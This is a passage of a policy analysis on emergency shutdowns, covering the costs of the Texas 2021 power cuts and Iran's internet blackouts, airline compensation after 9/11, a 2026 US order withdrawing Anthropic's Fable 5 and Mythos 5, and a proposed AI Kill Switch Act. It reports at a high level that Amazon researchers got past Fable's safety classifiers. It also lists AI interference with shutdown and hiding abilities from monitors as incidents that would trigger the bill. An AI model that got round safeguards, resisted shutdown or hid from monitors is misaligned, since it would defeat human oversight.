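Some of these conditions are harder to meet when a danger has no date, as with advanced AI. A company can still set a date itself, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed training its next model until January. But reaching that date does not show that the danger has passed, so someone has to specify a test result or a repair that would justify going ahead.

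Rivals would also need an agreement or an order to stop together, because no deadline would give them all the same reason to stop at the same time. AI models from different developers may well share a weakness, but the developers would first have to agree on how to demonstrate it. A company can still commit to a short pause on its own. But if the problem remains when the pause ends, the company has to extend the pause or go ahead anyway, and each extension adds to the cost and to the lead of any rival that carried on.

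A change freeze also depends on a version that is safe to keep running. Banks had repaired and tested their systems before they stopped making changes. If an AI model already in use is dangerous, a freeze would keep the danger in place and could delay a repair.

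## How the costs were counted and who paid them

Auditors could add up the cost of preparing computers for the year 2000 from invoices. Power cuts and internet blackouts leave few invoices because much of their cost is work that people could not do and goods they could not sell, so economists have to estimate it. For the Texas power cuts of 2021, estimates using the same basic method range from $4 billion to $35 billion.

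### The value of a missing megawatt-hour

The usual method multiplies the electricity that customers did not receive by the value of lost load:

cost = energy not served × value of lost load

*Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, written by Golding, Kumar and Mertens for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates the cost of the Texas power cuts from the value of the electricity not supplied. The cuts averaged about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 megawatt-hours. The paper values each megawatt-hour at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households, and puts the total cost at $4.3 billion, an average of about $4,360 per megawatt-hour.

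Other estimates of the missing electricity are close to theirs. *A Preliminary Study on the Role of Energy Storage and Load Rationing* (2021) simulated a shortfall of 920,000 megawatt-hours. *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design* (2022), by Cramton, who sat on ERCOT's board until 2021, gives an average shortage of about 10,000 megawatts over four days, or 960,000 megawatt-hours.

The value of each megawatt-hour is far less certain. The household figure is just under 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a Texan pays for electricity on an ordinary day, which is a poor measure of what heating is worth in a deadly freeze.

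The alternative is to ask customers. In 2024 ERCOT commissioned a survey that presented each respondent with eight imaginary outages. Households stated what they would pay to avoid an outage, and businesses estimated what it would cost them. From the responses, Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) put the value of lost load at $35,685 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage. Utility Dive reported that the state's utility commission adopted this figure that August.

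The averages combine customers with very different losses. For a one-hour outage, the survey estimated losses of $3,964 per megawatt-hour for households, $22,721 for medium and large businesses, and $666,907 for small businesses. A small shop may lose only a moderate sum in an outage, but it uses so little electricity that its loss per megawatt-hour is very high.

The overall value also varied with the length of the outage. It fell to $10,435 for eight hours, probably because some of the harm, such as a spoiled production run, happens at the start. It then rose to $13,581 for 16 hours, the longest outage in the published results.

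| Value per megawatt-hour | Source of the value | Cost of the Texas cuts |
|---|---|---|
| $4,360 | Golding and colleagues' average | $4.3 billion |
| $9,000 | Official Texas value in 2021 | $8.9 billion |
| $13,581 | Brattle, 16-hour outage | $13.4 billion |
| $35,685 | Brattle, one-hour outage | $35.2 billion |

The 16-hour value fits Texas best, since many people lost power for much longer than an hour. But the survey described an outage on a weekday afternoon, not days of freezing weather. Its household value for 16 hours was $1,091 per megawatt-hour, or about $35 for a home that would have used two kilowatts throughout. Few people whose pipes had burst, or who relied on an oxygen machine, would have accepted that as a fair price. Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford, so the method gives less weight to hardship among the poor.

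### What the Texas estimates leave out

Golding and colleagues also cite early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the freeze and outage together, about 20 to 30 times their own figure for the lost electricity. Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021) quoted a disaster modeller who thought preventive measures could have avoided about 90 percent of the losses.

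The larger estimates include damage that ice and cold would have caused even with the power on, so they overstate the cost of the cuts. The smaller ones omit contaminated water, most damage to homes, and deaths. UT News (2021) reported that a widely used calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory covered only outages of up to 24 hours and left out knock-on effects in the wider economy. The lost power probably cost between $4.3 billion and $80 billion, a range too wide to be much use in a compensation claim.

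Even a rough estimate can be enough to make some decisions. Golding and colleagues assumed one such freeze a decade, so avoiding a $4.3 billion loss would be worth up to $430 million a year. They estimated that protecting new oil and gas wells from the cold would cost $85 million to $200 million a year, and that equipping all the state's gas-fired power stations would cost at most about $95 million. If those measures prevented most of the outages, they would pay off even at the lowest value of lost load in the table.

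### Counting Iran's losses

For an internet blackout, the simplest formula multiplies the digital economy's share of national output by a day's output. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, used the International Monetary Fund's estimate of $371.2 billion for Iran's annual output, or about $1,016 million a day. An official had put the digital share at about 4 percent:

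0.04 × $1,016 million = about $41 million a day

Over the 88 days of the second blackout, that comes to about $3.6 billion, nearly 1 percent of a year's output.

The formula overstates the loss by assuming that the whole digital economy stopped, although domestic websites kept working and some firms were on the whitelist. It also assumes that businesses outside the digital economy lost nothing, which understates the loss. Factnameh, a fact-checking outlet, acknowledges this second problem and cites an advertising executive's estimate that more than 90 percent of online publishers lost at least 70 percent of their revenue.

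The digital share is uncertain. The same official said it had once been 4.72 percent, which would raise the daily loss to $48 million. If earlier blackouts caused some of the decline, the formula makes each new blackout look cheaper.

Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave a higher total in April. He put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, and losses including indirect damage at $70 million to $80 million. Over 88 days, the higher range comes to $6.2 billion to $7 billion. Kolahi seems to have assumed indirect losses were about as large as direct ones, and did not explain why.

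The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, had estimated the damage in January at 5 trillion tomans a day, or $32 million to $38 million depending on the exchange rate. Factnameh treats this as support for its own result and for Kolahi's direct figure. But Hashemi's estimate included side effects, and he attributed only a tenth of it to the core of the digital economy. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* assigns about $35 million to the core alone, but Factnameh's version is more convincing because it quotes the minister's breakdown. The three estimates of around $40 million therefore measure different things, and their agreement may be partly a coincidence.

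None of the daily figures separates losses caused by the blackout from losses caused by the war. A shop in Tehran that lost customers in March might have lost many of them to the air strikes anyway. The figures also omit damage that lasts after reconnection, such as firms that close for good and skilled workers who emigrate. Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses risked losing their jobs.

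### Whether anyone counted first

The FAA had no time to estimate costs on 11 September 2001, and ERCOT's operators had rules for when to cut power. Planners could have estimated the costs in advance. Consultants told ERCOT in 2013 that an accurate value of lost load would require a full survey of customers, but ERCOT did not do one until 2024.

In 2021 Texas had an official estimate of the cost of cutting a customer off, $9,000 per megawatt-hour, but used it mainly to set prices. The wholesale price of electricity could rise to that level during a shortage. Cramton calculates that a 1,000-megawatt power station running throughout the 103-hour crisis could have earned $927 million, nearly the cost of building a new one. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) used the same price to study whether protecting equipment would be profitable, and warned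 that the price did not represent the full cost to society.

Iran's authorities had more time. The minister published his estimate a month before the second blackout began, and the government could have reconsidered its decision on any of the next 88 days. Kolahi asked officials at the April meeting what cost-benefit analysis they had done before giving the order. RFE/RL, which reported his question, did not report an answer.

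### The break-even test

Suppose a shutdown costs C and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost L. Without the shutdown, the disaster has probability p₀, so the expected loss is p₀L. With it, the probability falls to p₁, and the expected loss is C + p₁L. The shutdown is worthwhile if C + p₁L is less than p₀L, which means:

p₀ − p₁ > C/L

If a shutdown costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost $20 billion, the shutdown has to lower the probability of disaster by more than 5 percentage points to be worth its cost. Decision-makers need to know only whether the reduction exceeds that threshold, not the exact probability.

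For Texas, L is the cost of a total grid collapse. Power stations need electricity to start, so after a collapse a few specially equipped ones have to start themselves and then help the others, which is called a black start. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, said this could have taken weeks or longer, according to Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021). Six of the 13 plants that ERCOT paid to be ready for a black start had outages during the storm. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that ERCOT officials spoke of a recovery taking months.

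None of these sources put a dollar figure on the collapse, but the value of lost load gives a rough one. Cramton's figures imply that Texans wanted about 50,000 megawatts on average. At the official $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the actual cuts cost $8.9 billion, and the thresholds are:

| Length of a total collapse | Loss | Required fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $10.8 billion | 82 percentage points |
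| Three weeks | $227 billion | 3.9 percentage points |
| Two months | $648 billion | 1.4 percentage points |

The last column depends on how long the collapse would have lasted. The choice of $9,000 does not affect it, because the same value appears in both C and L and cancels out. PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* reports that reconnection took six to 24 hours after Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, so the one-day case matches the slowest restoration there. Texas has few connections to neighbouring grids that could have helped it restart, so a day would have been very optimistic.

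If a collapse would have lasted weeks, the cuts on the first night easily pass the test. *When Minutes Are Critical*, a trade-press article in T&D World, asked whether Texas had really come within minutes of total collapse. But even if the chance of collapse was only one in ten, removing it would have cut the risk by ten percentage points, more than the threshold of 3.9.

The calculation also overstates the cost of the operators' order, because it attributes the entire shortage to them. ERCOT could not have supplied the missing electricity, so most of those customers would have lost power whatever the control room did. The order itself added a much smaller cost, mainly through avoidable harm such as cutting power to gas facilities. An hour without electricity would also surely cost more in the third week, when people have run out of water and fuel, than on the first day. Both corrections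 lower the threshold, but a gradual restoration would raise it, since some customers would get power back early.

### When nobody agrees on the loss

The Iberian blackout was accidental and ended within a day, but estimates of its cost still varied. Spain's main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion, according to Insurance Journal, and noted that some industrial ovens had been damaged and that refineries might need a week or more to recover. The Spanish government gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million (Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025)). Economists at a Spanish bank, CaixaBank Research, used consumer spending data to estimate less than €400 million.

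A precautionary shutdown that cost €300 million and might have prevented the collapse would have been worthwhile, on the lobby's estimate of the collapse's cost, if it lowered the probability of collapse by 19 percentage points. The threshold is at least 38 points on the government's estimate and at least 75 on the bank's. An official who expected a 30-point reduction would have had to choose between the estimates before deciding whether the shutdown was worthwhile.

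People can disagree even more about disasters that have never happened. Cramton thought a Texas collapse would have been "orders of magnitude worse" for people than the storm. To someone who believes a disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as a shutdown, the shutdown is justified if it lowers the probability of the disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can measure so small a change.

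A further difficulty in Iran's case is that people may disagree about whose loss counts. At a cost of $3.6 billion, a blackout that lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point would have been worthwhile only if the disaster meant a loss of at least about $360 billion, almost a year of national output. An official who feared the fall of the government might well have valued the loss that highly, but many of the protesters would have counted the government's fall as a gain.

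The test is most useful for exposing such assumptions. An official can use it to work out how large a loss they must be assuming, but not whether that assumption is right.

### Five billion dollars for the airlines

President George W. Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks. It gave airlines up to $5 billion in compensation and access to $10 billion in loan guarantees, under which the government would repay lenders if the airlines could not.

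The compensation covered direct losses from the ground stop and other losses from the attacks until the end of the year. GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2004) explains how officials divided the money. Passenger airlines shared $4.5 billion and cargo airlines $500 million. A passenger airline could receive its actual loss or its share of the fund, whichever was lower, and its share depended on how many seats it had been flying and how far:

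maximum share = $4.5 billion × the airline's seat-miles ÷ all applicants' seat-miles

An airline with a tenth of the seat-miles could therefore receive at most $450 million. If it had lost $600 million, it had to absorb the remaining $150 million, and if it had lost $300 million, it received that amount.

The Department of Transportation measured an airline's loss by comparing the airline's forecast from before the attacks with its actual results, then deducting savings and any gains that resulted from the attacks. This favoured airlines whose forecasts had been optimistic. The department generally refused to pay for the fall in the value of aircraft, because it was already replacing the revenue those aircraft would have earned and because an economic slowdown had begun before the attacks. In June 2004, three airlines were still in court challenging the department's rules on losses.

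The Department of Transportation paid quickly because it did not wait for final accounts. It paid about half the fund in a first round based on estimates. Airlines could claim up to 85 percent of their maximum from late October, and the full amount from the following April, once they had met audit requirements.

The fund also covered losses from the slump in travel after the attacks, so the $5 billion is not an estimate of what the ground stop cost. Most of the period the fund covered came after commercial flights had resumed.

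### Texans' bills and ERCOT's immunity

In Texas, much of the money went from customers to energy companies. Wholesale electricity and gas had become so expensive that suppliers ran up huge debts. Energy Innovation's *Lessons from the Texas Big Freeze* describes how some retailers and co-operatives went bankrupt, while others faced billions of dollars in extra costs that they would probably pass on to customers.

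In May 2021 Texas legislators were close to approving bonds that customers would repay through extra charges. A news report copied in plawiuk's *Texas’ “failsafe” generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe* (2021) gives the planned amounts as $4.5 billion for gas utilities, $2 billion for electricity co-operatives and $2.1 billion for electricity retailers. ERCOT would also get an $800 million state loan to pay companies still owed money. Versions of these proposals became law that June.

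The bonds spread the companies' debts over many years, which protected customers from a sudden rise in their bills. They did not compensate anyone for a frozen house or a lost week of work, though insurers covered part of those losses. Golding and colleagues cite estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion in insured losses, at most a quarter of the total.

Customers who wanted to sue ERCOT faced another obstacle after the state's supreme court ruled five to four in June 2023 that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from most civil lawsuits. One of the two cases came from CPS Energy, a city-owned utility in San Antonio (Supreme Court of Texas, 2023). CPS complained that ERCOT had underpaid it to make up for other companies' defaults. It also objected to the high prices, which had cost it $1 billion, according to the San Antonio Report. The Federalist Society estimated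 that the whole market was overcharged by $16 billion.

So the case was about prices and payments, not the order to cut customers off. But The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) reported that the ruling would probably also block lawsuits by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage.

The majority granted ERCOT immunity, reasoning that it was accountable to the state and that the legislature was dealing with its failings. The dissenting judges objected that ERCOT is a non-profit corporation and that the court had never before given immunity to a "purely private entity". JD Supra notes that the majority did not rule out constitutional claims.

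There is a good argument for protecting control-room operators from lawsuits when they have minutes to prevent a collapse, because fear of being sued may make them wait too long. But immunity for ERCOT as a whole also covers decisions that nobody had to make in a hurry, such as how to plan for winter and how long to keep prices at the maximum. The state could have protected emergency orders and still used a public fund to compensate the people they harmed, as Congress did for airlines.

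### Whether compensation secured cooperation

The airlines grounded their aircraft without any promise of money. The compensation law passed nine days after commercial flights resumed, so it cannot explain why the airlines obeyed or how long the shutdown lasted. It may have discouraged them from challenging the order afterwards, but they had little reason to do so anyway after an attack on that scale.

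A government that can force people to comply evidently does not need to compensate them for a shutdown. Iran's blackout lasted 88 days even though firms bore their own losses. Kolahi said only a small fraction of those whose jobs were at risk had any insurance. Businesses that wanted to reconnect had to pay carriers for the Internet Pro service, but a spokesman for Iran's Guilds Chamber pointed out that a shop with internet access could sell nothing online to customers without it.

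Payments elsewhere also came late, as with PG&E's bill credits, or not at all, as with the two German reactor owners that had not sued in time. Requiring companies to sue early for damages can make a temporary shutdown harder to keep in force.

Payment makes a shutdown easier when both sides agree on the terms beforehand. ERCOT pays some large electricity users to stand ready to disconnect, so they have no reason to dispute the order when it comes. Such contracts suit factories that can calculate what an hour's lost production is worth. They would be much harder to write for households, and on 15 February 2021 they could cover only a small part of the shortage.

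A standing promise to compensate companies may also discourage them from preparing for a crisis. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury’s Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026) warned that rescuing airlines during the COVID-19 pandemic might have had this effect by leading them to expect help in the next crisis. One remedy is to make companies give something in return. When the government helped America West Airlines in 2002, it received warrants, which let it buy the company's shares at a fixed price and so profit if the airline recovered.

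## The order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The public had had Fable for only three days, whereas Texans had depended on electricity all their lives when ERCOT cut it off. Fable was back on 1 July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to halt an AI model already in wide public use.

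### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Defenders want that ability to repair their systems first, but attackers can use it too. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners doing defensive security work. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, with the strongest safeguards it had ever used.

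The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who got past the classifiers might therefore get answers only to these harmless requests, or might gain access to the dangerous abilities. The two sides later disagreed about which had happened.

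Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to rule out the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was contesting this in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second quarrel, over an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved 111 organisations to use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

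### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan give this account, citing sources familiar with Amazon, but the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only broader concerns about advanced models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

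Accounts of the next day conflict too. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., mentioned an unspecified national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Whichever timing is right, Anthropic kept the models running until it received a legal order.

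The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

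The order did not bar Americans from using the two models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American, and Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete withdrawal anyway. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, Amodei said the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If that account is right, Anthropic did what the government wanted when it disabled the models for everyone.

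### How serious the finding was

The administration worried that only Fable's safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public, and Amazon had got past them. An official told Axios that the government restricted only Anthropic's models because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials also blamed the company's attitude. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that one complained of its "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

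Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it repeated Amazon's work, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, supported it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

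Whether Anthropic's tests rebut the government's case depends on what should trigger a restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. The first restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something other models don't already provide, and by that standard Anthropic's tests are a strong defence. The second restricts any model with a dangerous ability, on the grounds that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this second argument too easily, but it would cover nearly every advanced model.

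thezvi suggested an experiment that could have settled much of the dispute. It would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then check whether Amazon's technique made Fable exploit it. Anthropic later said that the technique had exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and officials offered no public evidence to the contrary.

The finding looks too small, on the public record, to justify an 18-day ban. A short pause is easier to defend, because nobody had finished checking the finding on 12 June. Even thezvi, who ridiculed the government's reasoning, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards.

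### An export rule for a hosted service

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau normally restricts a product by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular kind of sale now requires a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

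The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned an identifiable product and a suspect buyer, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign person in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

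The letter's main legal ground was also much narrower than its effect. Lutnick cited a regulation that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. The regulation names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers two other groups of countries. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Lutnick referred to an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" such services. The risk of diversion might justify limits on a customer likely to pass on access, but it is a strained reason to cut off British hospitals or Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

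A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives a reply but never the weights. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's user receives neither. In 2016 the bureau decided that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

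The Commerce Department could answer in two ways. The first is to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's replies to huge numbers of questions, copying some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

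The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers the other answer, that a model's reply could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop restricted hacking tools. That argument supports blocking dangerous replies, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those replies.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority plausible, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, when nobody outside the negotiations knew its wording. After publication, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many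 members thought existing law did not cover such use. The government's case is strongest for the model's weights and weak for ordinary conversations with the model.

### Who lost access

After the shutdown, many people went back to Opus 4.8, a slightly older model that had been Anthropic's best for general use until that week. Companies that had built Fable into their software had more to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, recommended tracing every internal tool that might call either model and checking whether their contracts and data rules allowed a substitute.

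One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it told a federal court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It is hard to believe that the harm was existential, because the model was only two weeks old and had been offline for most of that time. But Legion also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that claim did not depend on the size of its losses. A week later the government withdrew the restrictions, which were most of what Legion wanted a judge to stop.

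The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British users, and the Trump administration refused. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Neither country had relied on the models for long, and their politicians were reacting mainly to the discovery that Washington could withdraw an American model from allies overnight.

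Security specialists objected that the order took tools away from defenders. This objection is strongest for Mythos 5. Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the order also cut off Mythos, which selected organisations were using to repair their own software. Officials had some reason to include Mythos, given their suspicions about who had access, but they could have removed individual organisations instead.

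### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. The first talks ended two days later without a deal, but the two sides kept negotiating.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected security partners |
| 12 June | Disabled for everyone | Disabled for everyone |
| 26 June | Still disabled | Approved for more than 100 US institutions |
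| 30 June | Restrictions withdrawn | Restrictions withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | In use by approved US organisations; talks on others continue |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let companies and government agencies on an attached list use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A list could work because Mythos, unlike Fable, was available only to known organisations.

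Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refused harmless programming requests more often, so part of the burden of the settlement fell on users.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, share information about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited the company's commitments when he withdrew the restrictions, and reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. But *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce.

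The government kept much of its influence after the order ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 but was still consulting officials before extending it to more partners. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers. One person familiar with events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

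### Notice, evidence and appeal

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked when officials had first raised their concerns, what tests supported the order, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires before the department restricts an emerging technology.

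At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, which he said the law did not require (S&P Global (2026)). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, for the technical assessment. According to Anthropic, that centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought more highly of the original safeguards than the order implied.

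The public knows the wording of the first letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The government has not published its assessment or a standard for when a bypass is serious enough to justify a shutdown.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* proposes written notice, a fixed period for repairs and a route of appeal. Regulators would use stronger measures only if the repair failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe. An appeal would be a real change, because the 2018 law exempts decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. But a dangerous model would stay available during the repair period, and officials may not know at first how dangerous it is. A temporary order that lapsed within days unless the government produced its evidence would deal with both problems. Representative Eshoo's bill on communications shutdowns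 used a similar design.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days before the order. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to write a shutdown power into law. Kessler was less interested in new legislation and told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

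### Why the order worked

The order clearly passes the first two parts of the four-part test. The commerce secretary issued it, and Anthropic obeyed in less than five hours. It probably passes the third part, lasting as long as intended, because it stayed in force until the government chose to end it, though Lutnick had stated no verifiable condition for ending it. The last part, survival under review, is undecided. Congress asked questions but left the power in place, and the settlement came before a court could rule. Germany's reactor moratorium also looked successful at this stage, two years before judges found it unlawful.

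Only one company, Anthropic, had to comply, and it hosted both models. Its customers had an older model to fall back on, and most had barely begun to rely on the new one. These conditions made the shutdown quick, with fairly limited disruption, but they already held at lunchtime on 12 June, when Anthropic was still refusing. By the evening, it had received a legal order backed by criminal penalties, and that was what had changed.

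Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to fight the order. It was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the offering. thezvi thought the company would probably win if a judge considered the order's legality, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a settlement. Since Anthropic had these reasons to comply even with an unlawful order, its compliance is poor evidence that the order was lawful.

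The order is also poor evidence about stopping an AI system that has escaped human control. Officials feared what people might do with Fable, and nobody alleged that either model had acted on its own or resisted being switched off. Anthropic kept the weights and could restore the service when the government agreed. The same letter would have done much less to stop the use of an open-weight model.

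## Powers and means to shut down AI systems

Lutnick used an export rule against Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down an AI system. Six weeks later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill for this purpose, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

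### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

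The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill would never cover a model in the calendar year of its release, when people know least about it. The bill would avoid this problem if "system" means a whole product line, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle which meaning applies, because it would update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

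CISA would also have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

CISA would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder measures than a shutdown: slowing a system down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would use these measures when there was evidence of a "credible risk", and match them to how severe and immediate the risk was. CISA would have to take into account that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it could still leave the milder measures out of its rules.

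### An incident has to come first

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour by a system counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Some events count even if they harm nobody, such as interference with an instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

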